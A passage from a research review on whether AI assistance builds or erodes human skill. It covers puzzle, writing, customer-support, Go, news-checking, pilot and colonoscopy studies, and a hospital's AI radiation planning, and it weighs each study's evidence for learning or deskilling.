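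In a related experiment, published in May as *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) varied how much information participants got from each request. Participants could make one request per puzzle and learned the positions of either one object or three. Making a request reduced their score for a solved puzzle by 0.2 points.

The single position did not improve people's performance while they had the AI, and afterwards they did somewhat worse than people without it. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a small hint interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier. Three positions helped at the time and caused no average loss later, but the later results differed by starting skill. In the last phase, people who had started out strong placed 5.19 objects per minute, compared with 4.82 for strong starters without AI. Those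 who had started out weak placed 2.63, compared with 3.36 without AI. The weaker solvers had asked for hints earlier and more often, and were more likely than the stronger ones to say that they had found a strategy.

Wu and colleagues also compared AI users with non-users who had done about equally well at the start. People who had asked for help on more than 40% of puzzles later placed 4.15 of the six objects correctly and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 4.99 objects and 78 seconds for similar non-users. Lighter users did about as well as similar non-users. This seems to conflict with the August paper's finding that the number of requests didn't matter. But heavy users probably also spent less time thinking alone, and the May comparison didn't separate the effect of that from the effect of asking more often.

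The two puzzle papers may not be fully independent. Their AI groups differed in the prices and the amounts revealed, but they may share the same group without AI. Each reports 42 people in that group, and both cite the same ethics approval, but neither specifies whether the people were the same. If they were, and happened to be unusually quick learners, AI users would look worse by comparison in both papers.

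### From asking for help to reviewing proposals

Most of these experiments were short. Liu and colleagues' sessions took about 15 minutes, and the programming and puzzle studies took about an hour. The school trial ran over a term, but each exam came right after the practice. Experiments like these can't show whether a loss lasts until the next day, or whether people who use AI for years adapt to it.

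Some evidence covers longer periods. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It found that generative AI had reduced the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they gained from them. The study was observational and relied on differences in how susceptible the problems were to AI and in whether students were supervised. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised trial in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework showed lasting losses.

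AI help doesn't always lower later performance. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* (2026), people used an AI to find the root cause of a problem and then answered questions about it without the AI. The researchers found no sign that using the AI had harmed people's answers, and it modestly improved the answers of those with less education. But the questions were about the same problem, so people could do well by remembering the solution. The study didn't test whether they could solve a new problem.

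The loss could be larger for reviewers than for the participants in these experiments. A puzzle solver could think for 100 seconds before asking for help, and a programmer had to work out what to ask. A reviewer often sees the answer before thinking about the problem or forming a question. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less of the programmer.

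On the other hand, reviewers have to decide whether a proposal is right. The assistants in the fraction and puzzle experiments had the correct answers, so participants gained little by checking them. Someone who regularly looks for mistakes in an AI's work gets practice at finding them, even if she does less of the work herself.

The closest evidence comes from a study described by Trattner, in which people used an AI to help verify claims over several weeks. They were more accurate with its help. Their accuracy before using the AI in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week. Because the decline appeared right after AI use, some of it may have been a temporary loss of effort rather than a loss of skill.

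## How people learn from the proposals they review

People can learn from an AI's proposals by looking for mistakes and also by studying what the AI gets right. A good proposal can serve as a worked example, which is a problem shown with a good solution. Suppose a new doctor would have answered a message about a swollen knee by recommending rest. The AI's draft also includes a question about whether the patient has a fever, which could mean the joint is infected. If she notices the question, works out why it matters and asks it herself next time, she has learned something that writing her own reply wouldn't have taught her. She is more likely to notice the question if she has already thought of a reply to compare with the draft.

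In the trials with fractions, programming and school maths, people learned less when an AI gave them answers. In some other studies, people who had seen an AI's work did better afterwards when they worked without AI.

### Seeing a better letter

Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) tested this with cover letters in *Coach not crutch*. Online participants first edited a badly written letter and took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making the text easy to navigate. They then practised on a second letter, and finally had seven minutes to rewrite a third without AI.

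In one experiment, 2,238 people either practised with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the five principles, practised alone or did not practise. In the final test, people who had used the tool scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than people who had practised alone, although they had typed only about a quarter as much during practice. The difference was 0.41 standard deviations in a follow-up test a day later, which 87% of participants took. In that test, people who had practised alone did no better than people who had not practised.

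A later experiment with 2,003 people tested whether the benefit came from using the tool or from seeing its output. One group only looked at a letter the tool had rewritten and could not edit it.

| Compared with practising alone | Final test | One day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practised with the AI tool | +0.34 | +0.29 |
| Only saw the rewritten letter | +0.37 | +0.32 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so an advantage of 0.37 means the average person who had seen the example did better than about 64% of those who had practised alone. People who only saw the letter also spent about three minutes less on this stage. The next-day results come from a smaller group, because the researchers invited only 800 people back and 633 responded.

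Looking at a finished letter is close to reviewing a proposal, except that participants did not have to make a decision about it. They were also better prepared than reviewers at work often are, because they had just edited a similar letter and learned the principles that the finished one illustrated.

The scoring may have favoured people who had seen the tool's work, because the language model GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the tool followed. Someone who picked up the tool's habits, such as putting qualifications in a bulleted list, could score higher even if employers didn't care about lists. Two human raters agreed fairly well with the model on a sample of 100 letters. Other people read pairs of letters and chose which applicant to interview. They chose letters by people who had seen the example 52% of the time and letters by people who had practised alone 47%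 of the time, so the improvement seems real but modest.

The quality of the example probably matters. In another experiment, 2,997 people wrote a letter alone and improved it the next day. Some used the AI tool, some received comments and a rewritten version from a professional editor, and some searched Google for tips and examples. In the final test, the AI group scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than the editor group and 0.46 higher than the Google group. The AI's rewritten letters had followed the five principles more closely than the editors'. But the AI and editor groups did equally well on the interview question.

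Cover letters suit this kind of learning because much of what makes one good is visible on the page. Lira and colleagues point out that the answer to a maths or programming problem often doesn't show how to reach it. A programmer who approves a one-line fix sees what was wrong but not how to find such a bug.

### When the suggestions stopped

Some of the closest evidence to everyday reviewing comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 agents who answered small businesses' questions about a company's software. An AI system suggested replies and links to technical documents during each chat. Agents could send a suggested reply, edit it or ignore it. About 1,600 of them got the system at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with colleagues who didn't have it yet.

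Agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the system. Those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 problems an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. But this doesn't show that the new agents learned faster, because they may just have been sending better replies that the AI wrote.

Software failures provided a way to tell. The system occasionally stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours, so agents had to work without AI and had no chance to prepare. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer's test crashed the system, and the share of chats without suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how long these chats took, because they didn't know which chats had solved the customer's problem.

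When the system was working, chats were about 10–15% shorter than before the agents had it, and during outages they were about 15–25% shorter. During outages, agents who had used the system for one month were hardly faster than before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. This improvement is roughly what Wang and Baiocchi call a skilling effect.

How much agents learned also depended on whether they followed the suggestions. On average, they adopted 38% of them, by copying the text or typing something very similar. Agents who had followed many suggestions in their first month with the system became much faster during outages, while those who had often not followed them got no faster, even after months of access.

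Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying replies and seeing how customers reacted. The AI might suggest showing more sympathy or stopping to sum up the problem. An agent who never tries these won't find out that customers like them. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so those who followed more of them may simply have been keener to improve.

The size of the benefit is doubtful, because it would be strange if agents really worked faster without the AI than with it. The estimates are noisy, and the researchers warn that outages were rare and not necessarily random, so customers may have had different problems at those times. Outages also didn't always affect every agent, so some chats counted as unassisted may have included suggestions. And a shorter chat isn't always a better one. Still, these problems don't easily explain why the improvement grew over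 time and appeared mainly among agents who had followed the AI, so it seems likely that those agents had learned something from it.

### An explanation without an answer

Support agents saw suggested replies, usually without reasons for them. In a nutrition quiz, adding a reason did not help people learn when the AI also gave the answer.

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados contain a lot of fat. Participants needed each fact three times: in a first test, in a question with some form of help, and in a final test with a new pair of meals. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

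(final score − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% correct would score 0.5. (If the score fell, the researchers divided by the first score instead.)

The three experiments tested different kinds of help from a simulated AI. Participants got this help with some facts. For other facts, they got no AI help but received feedback after answering.

| Help from the AI | People | Learning with the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus the explanation |
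|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 251 | 0.206 | 0.189 | 0.325 |
| Answer and explanation, after the person's own answer | 268 | 0.121 | 0.157 | 0.354 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.342 | 0.138 | 0.320 |

All three kinds of AI help improved people's decisions at the time, but only the explanation without an answer taught them more than being told whether they had been right. Someone who reads that avocados contain a lot of fat still has to find the avocado and draw the conclusion. If the answer is also on the screen, they can choose it without thinking about the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and reached the same conclusions.

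In the second experiment, people committed to an answer and then saw the correct one with a reason. The researchers had expected them to learn from this, but they learned no more than from being told only whether they were right or wrong.

People did learn from the same explanation when it came as part of feedback on their answer. This may be because the feedback was definite, whereas people were told in the instructions that the AI was usually but not always right. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may read feedback more carefully than optional advice, or take explanations from human experts more seriously.

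These results come from a short online quiz in which the final test came within minutes, the AI never made a mistake, and the participants weren't experts. When the explanation appeared alone, green arrows pointed to it, which may have drawn extra attention. People who enjoy demanding thinking learned more from the explanation alone than others (0.388 against 0.255). Removing the AI's answer would be a large change for a reviewer, since there would be no proposal to accept or reject.

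### Studying a stronger player

Professional players of the board game Go have had years to learn from programs that play better than they do. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Professionals could study its moves but only guess at the analysis behind them. In October 2017 a free program called Leela Zero let players see the moves it had evaluated, its estimate of each move's chance of winning, and the sequence of play it predicted would follow.

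*Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from before and after AlphaGo's victory and the release of the Go program Leela Zero. For each move, the researchers calculated how much the player's chance of winning would have risen with Leela Zero's choice instead. The average was 3.5 percentage points. This gap barely changed after AlphaGo's victory but shrank markedly once Leela Zero was available, mainly in each player's first 50 moves. The researchers concluded that players needed to see the AI's reasoning as well as its moves to learn from it.

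Players doing compulsory military service provided a comparison group. They had little access to the programs, and their gap did not shrink noticeably. But they could also play in only about one tournament a month, so they had less practice of every kind. Karlsson, an essayist, suggests that Leela Zero may also explain the timing, because it gave players direct access to a strong program and let them study far more examples.

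Memorising the moves of superhuman programs cannot fully explain why professional Go players improved. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply. About 40% of the moves matched the choice of a superhuman program, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game had reached a sequence that no earlier game had followed, so players could not have memorised the best reply to so many new positions.

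Players also became better at inventing moves. Before the programs appeared, a move that took the game into a new sequence lowered the player's chance of winning by about 0.61 percentage points more than other moves did. Afterwards, the difference was about 0.09 points. *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025) describes a separate analysis of nearly 750,000 moves, which found that players made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI.

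Professional players compete without a program's help, so their games are a good test of unassisted skill. But they are also experts who study for a living, and the benefits are less clear for ordinary chess players. In *Who Benefits from AI?*, Riedl and Bogert (2024) followed 52,000 people who played against computer opponents on Lichess, a free chess site. After a game, players could ask a program to assess each of their moves and show the best alternative.

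People who used the analysis feature seemed to improve, but the effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for motivation. More motivated players asked for more analysis and improved more anyway. Players were about half as likely to request an analysis after a loss (11%) as after a win (21%), although their losses probably contained more mistakes to learn from. Stronger players were more willing to look at their losses.

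Riedl and Bogert could not observe motivation directly, so they inferred its influence partly from whether a player had used the feature before. Prior use could itself be related to improvement, which makes their finding of no average benefit less certain than their finding about when people ask for feedback.

### Checking the news with a chatbot

The study of claim-checking over several weeks that Trattner describes appears to be *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The study gave people both correct answers and reasons. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fake.

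In each session, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. The chatbot searched the web, looked for signs that a picture was fake and tried to persuade people of the correct answer. Participants then judged new items without the chatbot.

Participants were about 21 percentage points more accurate after the discussions than before them. But they were 6.8 points less accurate at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the new items at the end of each session, accuracy fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the last, almost entirely because participants got worse at recognising fake items.

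The larger fall may have been temporary, and the study can't show whether the chatbot caused it, because no group worked without AI. The evidence that people didn't improve is stronger, though they had little practice, with only four discussions per session. Even so, 18 of the 67 began sceptical of the chatbot's teaching and ended more confident that they were learning from it.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* links better unassisted judgement to conversations in which the chatbot asked guiding questions, and worse judgement to those in which it gave the answer immediately. The correlation between guiding questions and later success with fake items was 0.29. This is weak evidence, because Rani and colleagues tested 21 conversational strategies and some were likely to show a correlation by chance. The chatbot may also have asked more questions of people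 who were already better at the task.

### What makes a proposal worth learning from

The studies differ in whether people made their own attempt, saw a reason and got feedback:

| What people saw | Own attempt first | Reason | Feedback besides the AI's advice | Later performance without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten cover letter | On an earlier letter | Taught beforehand | None on their own work | Better |
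| Suggested support replies | Optional | Seldom | Customers' reactions | Faster |
| Nutrition answer and explanation | No | Yes | None | No extra learning |
| The same, after answering | Yes | Yes | None | No extra learning |
| Nutrition explanation only | No | Yes | None | Better |
| Go program's analysis | Yes | Likely results of each move | Wins and losses | Better |
| Chess program's analysis | Yes | Assessment of each move | Wins and losses | No clear average gain |
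| News chatbot's arguments | Yes | Yes | None | No improvement |

No single feature explains why people learned in some cases and not in others. People who try a problem themselves first have something to compare with the AI's proposal, but they still have to make the comparison. In the nutrition quiz, they could switch to the AI's answer without doing so. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which students learned more maths when they tried problems before seeing a language model's solutions. Trying first is probably most useful when people then have to explain or correct the difference between their answer and the AI's.

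A reason helps a reviewer learn only if it also applies to later cases. Someone who learns that avocados are high in fat can use that fact in the next question about avocados, but learning that no newspaper reported a particular event settles one headline and helps little in judging the next one. The news chatbot could also search the web, so some of its arguments rested on evidence that a person couldn't get by looking harder at the picture. Similarly, a reviewer who wants to learn from a diagnosis needs to know which symptom pointed to it, not just that the AI found a match in a database.

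Feedback shows whether a proposal is worth copying. A support agent can see within minutes whether a customer is satisfied, but a doctor who approves a drafted reply may never hear whether the patient recovered. If the draft was wrong and nobody tells her, she may learn to make the same mistake.

The proposal also has to be better than what the person would have done. In the support study, the least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems an hour with the AI. The most skilled fifth resolved no more than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar pattern in a randomised trial at the online retailer Alibaba, where agents could also adopt, change or ignore suggestions. Customers' ratings rose most for the agents who started with the lowest ratings and fell for those who started with the highest.

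Both results come from work with the AI switched on, so they don't show whether the best agents lost any skill. But the most skilled agents in the software company's support team followed more suggestions as time went on, even though they had little to gain from them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that these agents sometimes accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one. If so, they were getting less practice at something they already did well.

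## Whether experienced people lose skills they already have

The most skilled support agents had little to learn from the AI's suggestions, but they could lose skills they already had. A doctor who diagnosed patients alone for 20 years before she started reviewing an AI's diagnoses could also lose skills. She still examines patients and reads test results every day, but she may go months without having to think of a diagnosis herself. Whether she could still do so depends on how fast unused skills fade and how much practice she gets from reviewing.

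### How skills fade without practice

Psychologists usually measure skill loss by training people in a task, keeping them away from it for a while and then testing them again. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 178 results of this kind, most of them from laboratories. For each one, they calculated

d = (score after the break − score at the end of training) ÷ standard deviation

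The average was −0.95, so a typical person did worse after the break than about 83% of people had done at the end of training.

| Time without practice | Average loss (standard deviations) | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | About 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | 1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | 1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | 0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | 0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | 1.39 | 7 |
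| 181 to 365 days | 1.03 | 11 |
| More than a year | 1.27 | 3 |

The losses don't grow steadily with time, perhaps because researchers tested different tasks after different breaks. Half of the results come from breaks of a week or less and only three from breaks of more than a year, so the table is weak evidence about what happens over a career. Another meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with time either.

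The kind of task made more difference to how much skill people lost. Arthur and colleagues found an average loss of 1.15 on cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, and 0.75 on physical ones. The loss was 1.00 on tasks scored for accuracy and 0.32 on tasks scored for speed. Someone out of practice may therefore work almost as fast as before but make more mistakes, and a manager who only timed them wouldn't notice.

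People also lost slightly less when they had to recognise an answer (0.85) than when they had to recall it (0.96). Reviewers might likewise remain able to recognise a good proposal for longer than they remain able to produce one, though a difference this small is weak support for the idea.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which analysed 1,344 results from 457 reports, gives a better estimate than earlier work of how quickly people lose skills, at least those that involve movement. People who stopped practising had lost half of the accuracy they gained in training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months.

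There is less evidence on how fast people relearn. Arthur and colleagues left relearning out of their analysis. Tatel (2023) explains in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* that relearning can begin during the test itself. A golfer who hasn't played for a year may miss the first putt by two feet and then land the next nine within six inches of the hole. Her average over ten putts would hide most of what she had lost. Tatel used only the first attempt where he could, but many studies reported only an average, so he thinks the true losses are probably larger than the measured ones. Relearning isn't always quick, though. He cites research on tank crews in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore skills such as operating a missile launcher.

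These rates probably overstate how much skill an experienced reviewer would lose. Most people in these studies had only just learned the task, whereas a doctor with 20 years' experience has practised far beyond the point of first getting it right. Earlier reviews named such extra practice as the most important protection against forgetting, although Arthur and colleagues had too little data to confirm this. Reviewers also seldom stop using a skill altogether, and Tatel found that accuracy declined more slowly when people had occasional chances to perform the task during the break.

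### Airline pilots without their instruments' help

Airline pilots are in a similar position to experienced reviewers, because they learned to fly by hand and then spent years supervising automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined how this had affected their manual flying. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation, and the researchers recorded significant deviations from the correct speed, altitude or course.

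The researchers removed the automation in stages. With the autopilot off, pilots steered by hand but still followed instructions from a computer called the flight director. With the flight director off as well, they had to use their instruments to work out where to steer. With all the automation off, they also had to keep track of the aircraft's position and where it should go next in their heads.

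The pilots had kept their manual skills better than their cognitive ones. They could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, reports that they had become worse at tasks such as tracking their position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight is "flat-out intellectual work", and that the more worrying problems appeared there.

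This fits the larger loss that Arthur and colleagues found on cognitive tasks. It also suggests that disuse alone doesn't determine what people lose, since the autopilot had taken over the steering too. Casner and colleagues think pilots' cognitive skills may depend on how actively engaged they stay while the automation flies. A pilot who follows a computer's steering instructions is still practising control of the aircraft but has little need to work out the route.

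The simulator test compared levels of automation. Without a record of how well the pilots navigated before years of automated flying, it can't show how much skill they had lost, and some may never have navigated well. Sixteen pilots are also too few to estimate how common the problem is.

### Colonoscopies in Poland

The most direct evidence on experienced professionals who work with AI comes from colonoscopy. The doctor guides a camera through the large intestine and looks for growths called polyps while slowly withdrawing it. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Detection software analyzes the same live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp.

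Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. From then on, colonoscopies were randomly assigned, by date, to be done with or without AI help. According to Zhou's (2025) review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience.

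| Colonoscopies without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 795 | 648 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Cancers found | 6 | 8 |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused the whole fall, doctors working alone would miss every adenoma in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients.

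The main objection is that the study compared two periods, and other things changed between them, including the patients. The recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall in detection. The share of women dropped from 62% to 55%, and doctors find adenomas more often in men, so detection should have risen slightly. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), so the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before. The unadjusted ratio is about 0.73, so the adjustment made the fall look slightly larger. Unrecorded differences could still matter. Zhou notes that the paper doesn't make clear whether the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were all selected by chance.

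The doctors were also busier. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. The time they spent withdrawing the camera would help to test this, but the study didn't report it. Even a shorter withdrawal time would be hard to interpret, because doctors might have sped up after getting used to the AI.

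Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A change of habit could harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but doctors might be able to reverse it faster.

Margondai and colleagues cite a commentary arguing that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with the other outcomes, since neither adenomas per colonoscopy nor advanced adenomas fell significantly. The result for adenomas per colonoscopy is weak evidence against a loss. The number fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the confidence interval (from a fall of 0.24 to a rise of 0.01) only just included no change. The result for advanced adenomas is more reassuring, because these are the growths most likely to become cancer. But doctors found only about 90 of them, and the confidence interval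 includes a fall of nearly half.

The Polish result is a reason for concern, but it comes from one study with a weak design. In his review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez treats it as a signal that needs further testing.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they had detection software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. They performed 5,013 during the trial, and the researchers measured the share in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

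| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval includes 1, so the trial found no significant change. But that doesn't mean there was none. To see how large a fall the interval allows, convert the original rate into odds, multiply by 0.76 and convert back:

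odds before = 0.283 ÷ (1 − 0.283) ≈ 0.395

lowest plausible odds after = 0.395 × 0.76 ≈ 0.300

lowest plausible rate after = 0.300 ÷ (1 + 0.300) ≈ 23.1%

The trial's results are therefore compatible with a fall of about 5.2 points, from 28.3% to 23.1%, or a rise to about 30.6%. By a standard calculation that treats every colonoscopy as independent, a trial with this many colonoscopies by experienced doctors would miss a real five-point fall about a quarter of the time.

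The Norwegian interval also overlaps with the Polish one, at odds ratios between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio in that range would mean a fall of roughly two to five points for the Norwegian doctors. This comparison is rough because the studies counted different growths.

The small fall that Pedersen and colleagues observed may partly reflect a change in patients. The odds ratio adjusts for differences between doctors but not between patients. In the last phase, the experienced doctors saw fewer patients who were having a follow-up after earlier polyps or cancer, and these patients have polyps more often than others. Based on the trial's detection rates for each type of patient, this change alone would lower the overall rate by about 0.6 points, roughly half of the 1.1-point fall.

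The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than before they had it. They may already have been finding the polyps it marked, or they may have ignored it; some doctors found its sound signal disturbing. Either way, they had little reason to become dependent on it, so the trial may be weak evidence about people who rely heavily on their AI.

The less experienced doctors did benefit from the AI while they had it. Most of the rise to their final rate of 36.3% seems to come from which doctors performed the colonoscopies rather than from lasting improvement. Three of the seven performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. After adjustment for differences between doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). These doctors were also gaining experience throughout, with an average of about 17 months between first-phase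 and last-phase colonoscopies, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

### Why the colonoscopy studies may disagree

When researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and fade once doctors stop using AI. In that case, the Norwegian trial could have missed it, because its last phase averaged results over many colonoscopies, and a doctor who did badly in the first week without AI and then recovered would have looked almost unchanged.

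A study in Japan doesn't fit this explanation well. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed detection software in half of its colonoscopy rooms. The hospital's doctors, like the Polish ones, worked both with and without AI during the same period. The study compared 2,356 colonoscopies in each kind of room, matched for patient characteristics, and tracked each group's progress with a running total of results. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the others didn't change significantly.

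| | Poland | Norway (experienced doctors) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use at the time of the unassisted work | On other patients | None | On other patients |
| Growths that counted | Adenomas and cancers of any size | Polyps of at least 5 mm | Adenomas |
| Time covered | Three months before and three after | First and last phases about ten months apart on average | Three years |
| Unassisted detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2%, not significant | Did not fall |

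The Japanese study is reassuring about long-term use, but it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that three more years of experience may have made up for any loss of skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the findings, acknowledges that they come from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

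The studies measured different outcomes, which could also explain some of the disagreement. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size but left out a type of flat growth that can also become cancerous. The Norwegian trial included those growths but excluded anything smaller than 5 millimetres, and doctors judged size by comparing each polyp with their instruments. If AI use makes doctors worse at noticing very small adenomas, only the Polish study would detect it.

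This explanation would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. Doctors probably have the most opportunity to lean on the software when looking for small growths. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of detection methods, reports that much of the extra detection from AI consists of tiny adenomas. No study has tested the explanation directly. If it is right, the loss is real but less dangerous than it would seem from the six-point fall.

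How much a loss matters also depends on how often doctors work without AI. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7% to 44.7%, a gain of 8 points. A hospital with that gain when using AI and the Polish loss of 6 points when not using it would need to use AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies to find adenomas in more patients overall than before it adopted AI. Patients would be worst off at a hospital that had the software but used it only occasionally. This is only an illustration, because the gain and the loss come from different hospitals.

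### Doctors who trained with AI

Another Polish study compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the first 1,000 unassisted colonoscopies that each of six doctors performed after training. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the three who had trained without it. The AI-trained doctors also took about a minute longer to withdraw the camera, though withdrawal times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that these doctors learned to look more thoroughly because of frequent alerts during training.

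This result concerns skill formation, because the trainees had no established skill to lose. It is also less certain than 6,000 colonoscopies might suggest. The confidence interval of 2.9 to 7.6 points reflects the number of patients, but the study compared only three doctors with three others, and detection rates vary greatly between doctors. In Norway, doctors' rates before they used AI ranged from 11.6% to 46.2%, though on a different measure. A five-point gap between two groups of three could easily come from which doctors happened to be in each.

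### Marks on a live image and options to choose from

On a colonoscopy video, AI software draws a box to propose where the doctor should look again, but it leaves most of the work to her. She still has to steer the camera, clean the intestine wall and look behind its folds, because the software can't mark a polyp that never appears on the screen. If she looks carefully, she practises searching in every colonoscopy, with or without AI.

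A doctor who chooses from an AI's list of diagnoses gets less practice at searching for possible diagnoses, so the colonoscopy studies may underestimate how much skill people lose when they review options. The pilots may be a closer comparison, since they too had stopped working out for themselves what should come next.

AI marks on a moving image carry their own risk because polyps pass out of view within seconds, and a doctor who has begun to wait for the software to mark them may miss one for good. Someone who reviews a written list can usually take longer over a doubtful case. Zhou and Pedersen et al. both mention an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across colonoscopy videos when they had AI. A doctor who kept that habit on days without the software would probably find fewer polyps, even if she could still recognise every polyp she looked at.

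The colonoscopy studies tested perception, which research on fading skills largely leaves out. Arthur and colleagues say that perceptual skills were not a main focus of their analysis and suggest that future work examine whether people retain them differently. The faster loss of cognitive skills is therefore not evidence of how quickly a doctor would get worse at spotting polyps, and is more relevant to people who plan, diagnose or write code.

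### A year of reviewing radiation plans

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied people whose work is much closer to choosing among options. For a year, they followed a North American hospital system that had introduced AI to plan radiation treatment for cancer. A plan has to direct enough radiation at the tumour while sparing healthy organs. The AI, which the paper calls RadPlan, drafted plans, which staff reviewed and adjusted.

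The study included 42 people: 15 doctors, 12 physicists, 7 dosimetrists (specialists who design the plans) and 8 administrators. The researchers conducted 24 interviews, held five workshops and watched staff think aloud in 52 working sessions.

With the system, planning was 15% faster and the plans were slightly better by the hospital's usual measures, but some staff felt that they were changing in ways those measures didn't show. One senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He said he used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. A dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two because the AI's plans looked good enough.

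Ehsan and colleagues call such changes "asymptomatic" because they cause no visible errors at first. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand. One thought she would struggle to keep up with her caseload if the hospital took RadPlan away. However, some experienced doctors became more careful with unusual cases, where they trusted their own judgement over the AI's, and a few people deliberately kept up their manual planning.

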